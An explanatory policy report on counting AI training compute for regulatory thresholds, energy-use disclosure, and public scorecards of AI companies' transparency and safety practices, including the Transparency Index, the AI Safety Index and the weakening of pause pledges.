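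In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) reject both of the industry's exclusions. Casper is at MIT, Bailey is at Stanford, and Schreier is at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI that also funds Casper and Bailey. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned branches and the training of a teacher model, since developers would otherwise have a reason to move work into whatever is exempt. Developers could leave out free resources that others have released openly, and work done only to reduce risks to society, but they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report.

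The rules for companies covered by the AI Act are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In an annex, the Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they reject. Developers can leave out repeated calculations, safety testing, training a teacher model, and experiments that helped only by teaching staff something. They may use any method they believe to be accurate to within 30%.

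Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test in a study that doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would count an operation only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. This excludes the compute used for discarded branches, for training a teacher model, and for generating synthetic data that other models could reuse. They acknowledge that the AI Act itself mentions synthetic data generation among the compute to count.

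### One project, four totals

Suppose the developer in the example also spends 1×10²⁴ FLOP on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning. Discarded branches take 2×10²⁴. A teacher and its synthetic data take 1.5×10²⁴, of which 1×10²⁴ goes on training the teacher and the rest on generating data that the developer keeps private. The table gives what each rule book would count, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

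| Activity | Industry brief | Academic principles | Commission guidelines | Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Post-training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Repeated calculations | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Discarded branches | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 8.2 | 14.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

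The same model falls below the EU's threshold on the narrowest count (8.2×10²⁴) and above it on the fullest (1.41×10²⁵).

Some of these entries rest on assumptions. The industry column leaves out the teacher and its data because the brief has no rule on them. Including both would bring the total to 9.7, still below the line. The academic column assumes that the developer built the teacher itself and did none of the post-training purely for safety. If all the post-training had been for safety, the total would be 13.1, still above the line. The Research Centre column omits repeated calculations because the design formula does.

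The Commission's total is less certain, because its annex doesn't mention discarded branches. The table leaves them out because a branch that taught the staff what not to do looks like an exempt experiment. But under the annex, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100, because it needed them to find those ten. A developer that trains several versions and keeps the best could be in much the same position. Counting the discarded branches would raise the total to 10.7, above the threshold of 10. However the compute is split between training the teacher and generating data, the total exceeds 10 only if the branches are counted.

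With the 30% margin, a developer that reports 8.7×10²⁴ in good faith might have used up to 1.13×10²⁵. Any honest estimate above about 7.7×10²⁴ could belong to a model that is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that thresholds differ by factors of ten, so errors of this size matter little when regulators want to know roughly how large a model is. The errors are still very important to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

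### How exemptions could change what developers do

An exemption can encourage developers to do more of the exempt work. The Commission lets developers leave publicly accessible synthetic data out of the count, so the developer in the example could subtract 0.5×10²⁴ by publishing its data. Its rivals could then use the data too, which is probably a strong deterrent. Casper and colleagues foresaw a similar trick with models, in which a developer openly releases a half-finished model and then leaves it out of the count as a freely available resource. They suggest that developers should still have to count anything they released themselves in, say, the previous six months.

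The exemption for teacher models may be easier to exploit. A developer could use a lot of compute to train a large model, use that model to train a smaller one, and count only the smaller model's training. Developers have good reason to do this anyway, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A regulator therefore couldn't easily tell whether a developer was also trying to lower its count. The argument for the exemption is that one teacher may help to train many models, and nobody has a reliable way to divide its compute among them.

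Experts disagree more sharply about whether to count safety work. Casper and colleagues want to exempt it so that developers don't cut back on it to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting training techniques based on their purpose, since training that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. The Commission's rule avoids some of this difficulty by exempting tests, which don't change the model. A developer could therefore test a model for dangerous abilities without raising its compute count, but training the model to refuse dangerous requests would still add to it.

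The boundary also affects companies that adapt another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's obligations only if their changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is 2.7×10²⁴ on the narrow count and 4.7×10²⁴ on the full one. Counting more of the original developer's compute would therefore let other companies use more compute to modify its model before they take on these obligations.

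### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

The best-known argument over a reporting boundary was about the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. When the Chinese company released V3 in December 2024, it put that cost at just under $6 million, far less than people expected for such a capable model. It calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

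Casper and colleagues consider the $6 million figure misleadingly low. DeepSeek had improved V3 by distillation, which means training it on the output of a stronger model, in this case one from its R1 series. The figure left out what DeepSeek had spent on that stronger model. They argue that if a legal threshold had depended on the figure, the same accounting would have let an expensive project pass as a cheap one.

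On the other reading, DeepSeek reported a narrow figure and labelled it correctly. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the total covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. An engineer estimating the cost of repeating the final run needs this number. The problem arose when people quoted it as the cost of developing V3 from scratch.

The cost of training the teacher model probably explains less of the gap than Casper and colleagues suggest. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. At the same prices, that would add roughly $1 million. DeepSeek may have used a different version, with a different cost, as V3's teacher, but the larger omission is probably the cost of research and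 failed experiments.

Under either reading, V3's training run alone would have stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the design formula gives about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Everything DeepSeek left out would have had to use about twice as much compute as the training run for the total to reach 10²⁵.

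### Whether compute still indicates capability

Even an exact count is useful only if models with more training compute tend to be more capable or more dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as a first filter for finding the models that regulators should examine more closely. They argued that it is easy to calculate, that it is available before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They also considered it hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model.

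They thought evaluations of the model itself, not compute, should decide which safety measures a developer has to take, because compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for harm. A compute threshold used as a filter can make some mistakes if the later tests are good. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some extra testing, but a dangerous model below it may escape attention.

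Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argued that compute is becoming a worse proxy. Google has an interest in the question, since the rules apply to its models, but the essay supports its argument with examples. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining took up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models:

- Reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems, can produce large gains from little compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch thinks that o1 was probably GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.
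- Distillation can pass on most of a teacher's ability cheaply. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.
- Better software around a model can make it more useful with no further training, as coding tools and web search do.

These examples weaken the claim that evading a compute threshold means accepting a less capable model. A developer that wanted to stay under 10²⁵ could cut pretraining and make up some of the loss with reasoning training or distillation from a teacher model. Gaming then becomes more attractive in the gaming model described earlier, because the developer gives up less to get a low count.

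Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining, which would give 7.2×10²⁴ in the worked example. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But it usually used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they thought measuring it was impractical because developers repeat it so often. Their argument was soon out of date. A year later, the Research Centre study, to which Heim also contributed, counted post-training and noted that DeepSeek had used about 20% of R1's compute for it. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, a rate that couldn't last long but was enough to make reasoning training a large part of the total.

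The two sides partly agree on policy. Epoch still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear among the models with the most compute, and thinks a threshold can help identify them. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so a small model with unusual abilities can still come under the rules. But the Commission would have to notice the model first, and a compute report wouldn't help it do that.

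### Where to put the line

Thresholds also become outdated as developers train larger models. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose. One of its examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below this at 7.5×10²² FLOP. Another, with only 600 million parameters, exceeds it at 1.3×10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. A small model can therefore exceed a compute threshold that a much larger one falls below.

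Erben and colleagues recommended raising the higher threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They warned that regulators would otherwise have to examine too many models, including older ones that probably pose little risk. They were very unsure how many models there would be. Their forecasts for different dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure, and tens of models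 were expected to exceed the existing one in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

With a threshold of 10²⁶, the worked example would fall well below the line under every rule book, but the same dispute would arise over larger models. The full count in the example is 1.7 times the narrow one, so a similar project with a narrow count of 6×10²⁵ would have a full count just over 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler argued that the exact counting method isn't critical while the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 1.7 in less than five months, so a developer's next large model will probably cross the threshold under any method, although the method still determines whether the rules apply to its current one.

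### From operations to electricity

Readers can't estimate energy use well from a FLOP count unless they also know which chips did the work. Chip-hours are more helpful. If each of the 2,500 chips in the example draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, the twelve-week run uses about 5 million kilowatt-hours. At a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses about 6 million kilowatt-hours for the run.

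A compute count that is fair for judging a model's capability may be a poor basis for estimating energy use. The industry brief excludes repeated calculations because they don't improve the model, but the chips still use electricity to run them. Discarded branches and teacher models use electricity too. The narrow count in the worked example omits 42% of the operations that the developer paid for, so an estimate of the project's electricity based on that count would be too low by roughly the same share.

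*Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025) cites an estimate that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and a forecast that they will use 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Other forecasts vary widely, because some start from the number of questions people ask and others from the number of chips manufacturers sell. Planners need better figures, because grid operators have to decide which power lines to build before they know which forecast is right.

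### Energy per prompt

The energy used to run a model is usually reported per request. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. When it counted only the AI chips while they were busy, as many earlier estimates had done, it got 0.10 watt-hours. The larger figure also includes the servers' ordinary processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and the data centre's overhead. Neither figure includes training, the networks outside the data centre, or users' own devices.

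To its credit, Google chose the boundary that made it look worse. But a median can be low even when a few prompts use a lot of electricity. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth prompt, which asks for a long report, uses 10, the median is 0.24 watt-hours but the average is 1.2. Google didn't publish the average or the number of prompts, and a reader needs both to work out the service's total use.

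Google's carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, also reflects its purchases of clean energy. In an example from Jhaveri and Palat, Meta reported 273 tonnes of carbon dioxide from its data centres in 2022 after counting the clean-energy credits it had bought, while an analysis based on the electricity grids it used put the figure at over 3.8 million tonnes. Jhaveri and Palat call this a 19,000-fold increase, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 14,000.

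Estimates of water use vary just as much. Jhaveri and Palat write that a short session with a language model can indirectly use half a litre. Google's figure was 0.26 millilitres per prompt, so a session of twenty prompts would use about 5 millilitres, roughly a hundredth as much. Part of the difference is that Google counted the water its data centres use for cooling but not the water power stations use to generate the electricity.

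Mistral used a much wider boundary, which included manufacturing the equipment. In July 2025 it published a life-cycle analysis of its Mistral Large 2 model, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Training the model and running it for 18 months had produced 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 281,000 cubic metres of water. A 400-token response, about a page of text, accounted for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water.

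Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, and its carbon figure is nearly 40 times Google's. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two companies measured responses of different lengths, drew different boundaries and treated clean-energy purchases differently. Mistral also didn't publish the electricity used per response, the one figure that would have allowed a more direct comparison. A customer who compared only the published numbers would penalise Mistral for including more in its count.

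### AI Energy Score

A shared test avoids some of these problems. AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face, Salesforce and their partners launched in February 2025, runs each model on the same type of Nvidia chip with the same 1,000 requests. It covers ten tasks, including writing text, summarising and generating images. The organisers measure the energy the chip uses and give the model one to five stars relative to other models on the same task.

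The score leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling, so it resembles Google's narrower figure. That is reasonable for comparing models, since the same model could run in an efficient data centre or an inefficient one. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a small model that summarises poorly can earn more stars than a large one that summarises well, and a customer who has to ask again may use more energy overall.

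Developers of open models have little choice about taking part, because the organisers can download their models and test them without permission. Developers of closed models have to run the test themselves and submit the results. Salesforce did this for some of its models at launch, but the best-known closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were missing from the first leaderboard.

The developers missing from the leaderboard may have had reasons other than the poor results that unravelling theory would infer. A developer might not want rivals to work out its running costs, which depend heavily on energy. Google also runs Gemini largely on chips of its own design, so a test on an Nvidia chip might be a poor guide to the energy Gemini actually uses. The leaderboard therefore covered models that anyone could already test more completely than the popular services that people know least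 about.

### Whether disclosure has changed anything

Jhaveri and Palat argue that companies build ever larger models without optimising their use of energy and materials because no requirement or benchmark gives them a reason to. This may underrate the savings on electricity, which, as with PUE, give companies a reason to improve even if they don't publish their energy use. Google said that its energy use per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the twelve months before its report, through better models, software and hardware. Publication can't have caused an improvement that came before it, though staff may have worked towards an internal version of the metric.

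It is unclear whether any of these disclosures has changed how a developer designs a model or which model a customer buys. The effect on customers would be hard to isolate because efficient models are usually cheaper to run, so a company that switches to a five-star model may only have wanted a lower price. A better test would compare models just above and just below a star boundary, which use nearly the same energy but have different labels, to see whether customers preferred the ones with the extra star.

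Energy per query may not remain a useful unit. Jhaveri and Palat note that it is now an incomplete measure when AI agents plan and act on their own. One request to an agent can lead the model to generate text hundreds of times, so a developer could report a low figure for each response while using far more energy on each task.

They propose that the American government agree on standard metrics, start with a voluntary reporting programme and then make reporting compulsory. The compulsory stage might cover data centres with more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment, and developers that train models above a set compute budget. Identifying those developers would require a FLOP count, so the government would first have to decide what developers can leave out of the count. In the EU, the internal note from early 2026 listed energy reporting among the tasks to set aside that year.

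## Public scorecards of AI companies' transparency and safety practices

Outsiders can grade AI developers on what they leave out, including compute and energy figures. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several scorecards, hoping that companies will improve to avoid embarrassment or to win customers. The scorecards grade companies on many indicators and combine the results into one score.

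A Stanford-led team launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running of these scorecards, in October 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other products can build on. The index grades only disclosure, so a developer that reveals very high energy use earns the same point as one that reveals low use.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and compute that went into a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it. Two team members scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

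Each company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them or publish more. In 2025, companies clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

### Why the average rose and then fell

| Edition | Developers scored | Who prepared the reports | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
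| October 2023 | 10 | Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7) and index team (6) | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, new disclosures account for nearly four-fifths of the 21-point rise. Several developers revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. Other disclosures were easier to make, such as a statement that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

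The index deserves much of the credit for this improvement. Within months of the first edition, companies made the disclosures in reports that the index team had asked them to write. Some might have published the same facts anyway, and Bommasani and colleagues claim only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement.

The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret, because the team rewrote most of the index. It kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Many indicators became stricter. A developer used to get a point for describing what its model could do as vaguely as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier. A developer that rents its computers can now earn a point for energy use by saying it doesn't have the figure and naming the cloud company that does.

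The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points, while the five developers that left had averaged about 63 the year before. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49, so roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall came from the change in the list. The remaining six points reflect both the stricter indicators and any changes in what the companies did.

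Those nine companies also moved in different directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the other seven all lost points. Six companies have been in every edition:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
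| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The individual facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a real decline than any of these averages. In 2024 AI21 reported its model's training compute (6×10²³ FLOP), training data size, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

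Some of the index's other examples are less convincing. It counts Meta's hardware disclosure as a partial step back because Meta had earlier reported the number of chips, but later reported the type of chip and 7.38 million chip-hours instead. Chip-hours are arguably more useful than a chip count.

Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting compute but withholds its own FLOP count. It told the index team that the figure, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. This suggests that agreeing on a counting rule won't by itself get the largest developers to publish their counts.

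The share of contacted companies that agreed to file reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 also sell to businesses.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the index team wrote. Part of this gap exists because only the company can supply unpublished facts. But the companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that anyone could check from public material. They are therefore more open to begin with, though probably not twice as open.

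The team tried using an AI agent to help research the companies that didn't file. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its work. If agents like this make research cheaper, refusing to take part will protect a company less, though an agent can't find facts that a company has never published.

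### Whether large developers aim for the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the five companies in the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They scored between 31 and 46, below the three leaders and mostly above the rest. The index team suggests that large developers want to avoid very low rankings but have no incentive to be highly transparent.

The scores don't fit this explanation especially well, though it is plausible. A company that cared about staying off the bottom should have reacted when its score began to slip. Meta dropped from first among ten developers in 2023 to ninth among 13 in 2025, and it avoided last place partly because the team had added some very secretive companies. Anthropic, the highest scorer of the five, didn't write its own report in 2025, though it responded to the draft.

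Shared commercial interests may also explain the pattern of disclosures. Every indicator is worth one point, so a company that only wanted a respectable total could reach it in many ways. But Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, labour and compute. They compete for the same customers and have similar secrets to protect, so they may find the same things easy to publish and the same things hard. Large companies also have staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn points elsewhere in the index.

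In the unravelling argument's terms, this is a case of high disclosure costs, and shame about rankings may have little to do with it. If companies feared last place, a steward could encourage disclosure by publishing the rankings more prominently, but this would do little about training compute if they withhold the figure because of competitors.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety practices as well as openness. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's policy for testing and controlling its most capable models. Existential safety means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

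The institute's staff collect public evidence and send the nine companies a survey, which five answered this time. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains the experts know about. They judge companies against an absolute standard and can weight the indicators within a domain however they like. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

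| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Four large American developers have better grades than in the first edition, but small changes in score mean very little. OpenAI's latest score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report lists its grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text. If one of four experts grading a domain marks a company a full letter lower than before, the company's overall score falls by about 0.04, which is more than the 0.02 that separated OpenAI from a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers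 can't see how much the experts disagreed.

Larger grade changes may also have several causes. The latest edition added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. In that edition, xAI fell to an F, the index's reviewers criticised the mass generation of sexual images with its Grok chatbot, and the company failed for the first time to return the survey. The index doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the lower grade.

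The institute also advocates policies of its own. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it now recommends that companies restore their earlier pledges to pause. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or for not cooperating with it.

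Mistral, which came last, disagrees with much of the thinking behind the index. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks from frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them. If they are right, a customer learns little from a failing grade for existential safety. A rough check is to average the letter grades without the two domains where the institute's views matter most, existential safety and information sharing. The order barely changes. Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai, and Mistral is still last, with an F in all four remaining domains. Those domains aren't neutral either, but Mistral's last place doesn't depend on its views about existential risk or on the survey.

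The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. A higher grade may therefore mean that a company improved its practices, or only that it described its existing ones more fully.

Unlike most of these scorecards, the AI Safety Index includes some outcomes, such as lawsuits and documented incidents. But a chatbot with a billion users will probably be involved in more incidents than one with a million, even if the more popular chatbot is safer. New York adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill their patients were, and a fair comparison of chatbots would need to adjust for at least the number of users and what they used the chatbot for. The Transparency Index found that no company publishes detailed figures on how much people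 use its flagship model.

### Weaker pledges to pause

The latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, but under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, it only promises to consider a pause, and the decision depends partly on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. According to one of the index's reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and Meta has also retreated.

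The argument for conditional pledges is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But a single company that refuses to stop can release all the others from their pledges. Suppose four developers reach the same danger level and one carries on. The other three must stop if their pledges are unconditional, but not if the pledges apply only when every competitor stops. The reviewers think this encourages a race to the bottom.

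In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that these statements all depend on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify, and that none of the companies has committed to stopping first.

Despite the retreat, Anthropic kept its overall C+ and got the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−. Reviewers liked its detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat modelling, although one thought its retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Because the reviewers choose their own weights, readers can't tell how much the weaker pledge lowered Anthropic's marks. A company can make its framework longer and more precise while committing to less, and still get a good grade.

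Penalising a retreat more heavily would favour companies that make strong pledges they don't intend to keep, because a pledge to pause requires nothing of a company until it reaches the danger level. A company that admits it won't pause alone would score worse than one that promises to without meaning it. To judge whether a pledge is sincere, a steward needs evidence of what the company did when it came close to one of its own limits.

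### The White House and Seoul commitments

Researchers have also checked some of the voluntary promises AI companies have made to governments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and nine more had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. They adapted the method of the Transparency Index, which two of the four researchers had also worked on.

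The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with the companies' individual scores.

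A zero here means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, so some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half of the 16 companies made no such models and earned points without doing any work. The average among the other half was 84%. All 16 also earned a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a government-run consortium, but Wang and colleagues could credit only seven with belonging to one that shared information about risks.

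The study compared companies at one date, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published information about their models' capabilities, for example, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. Companies in the first group of signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group, but Wang and colleagues suspect the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the same selection problem that made Responsible Care hard to evaluate.

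The White House scores also rank companies very differently from the Transparency Index:

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Transparency Index (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | – |

IBM publishes far more than OpenAI about how it builds its models, but there is more public evidence that OpenAI does the specific things companies promised the White House. Scorecards can therefore accurately rank either company higher, depending on which of these they measure, and each company can cite the ranking that favors it.

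The second set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

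The Seoul commitments probably led more companies to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. But the commitments don't account for all of these frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs in 2023 and other companies were also preparing for new laws in Europe and the United States.

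It is less clear that the frameworks changed how companies work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, and many of their commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had complied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it could technically keep the Seoul promise by raising a threshold that its next model would otherwise cross.

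Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also supplies the AI Safety Index's indicators and much of its evidence on safety frameworks. The index's experts assign their own grades, but their low marks for frameworks aren't fully independent of SaferAI's. The index also gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments. One of these companies, Z.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

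### Changes that companies made after a grade

There is good evidence, mainly from the 2024 disclosures, that the Transparency Index has led companies to publish more, at least for a while. The index team also says that its 2025 edition led some companies to describe how they protect their model weights, and eight of the 13 developers now do so. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other facts. Only six companies appear in both this edition and the White House study, and the questions differ, so the apparently large improvement since that study is uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they also changed the security itself.

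IBM, which scored 95, is the clearest example of a company working towards the score. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples the index team sent out. IBM had to publish real facts to earn the points, so this isn't gaming in the harmful sense. It also advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, so a high score helps it sell them. As with PUE, where the incentive was lower electricity bills, the metric seems to work best on a company that already has a commercial reason to improve.

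Changes to safety policy are harder to trace to a grade. The AI Safety Index lists each company's recent progress, but its summary doesn't link any of it to an earlier edition. Meta's improvement followed a change of leadership and an expanded safety framework. The institute also notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The best-documented policy change, Google's addition of harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, also has a legal explanation, since it matches a risk listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

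Scorecards may have more influence through people who can pressure companies. Wang and colleagues describe a study of Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded technology and telecoms companies since 2015. The study, based on interviews with companies and campaign groups, found that the ranking had given social movements clear, newsworthy information. The Transparency Index team says that policymakers drew on the index's first edition for the transparency rules in the EU AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress.

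This kind of influence takes years, and not everyone who runs a scorecard can maintain it that long. The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year to produce. One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, ran two other trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. As of July 2026, neither had been updated since September 2025.

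## Safety test results as reported numbers

A safety benchmark tests the model itself, whereas the scorecards grade companies on what they publish and promise. The test is usually a fixed set of requests, and the score is how often the model responds acceptably. An outsider can repeat it, which makes it closer to a car's fuel test. But two developers' scores are comparable only if the test measures safety in both cases, and researchers have found that many tests largely measure something else.

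### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether models score well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They combined chat models' results on twelve capability tests, including tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They adjusted the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

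| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
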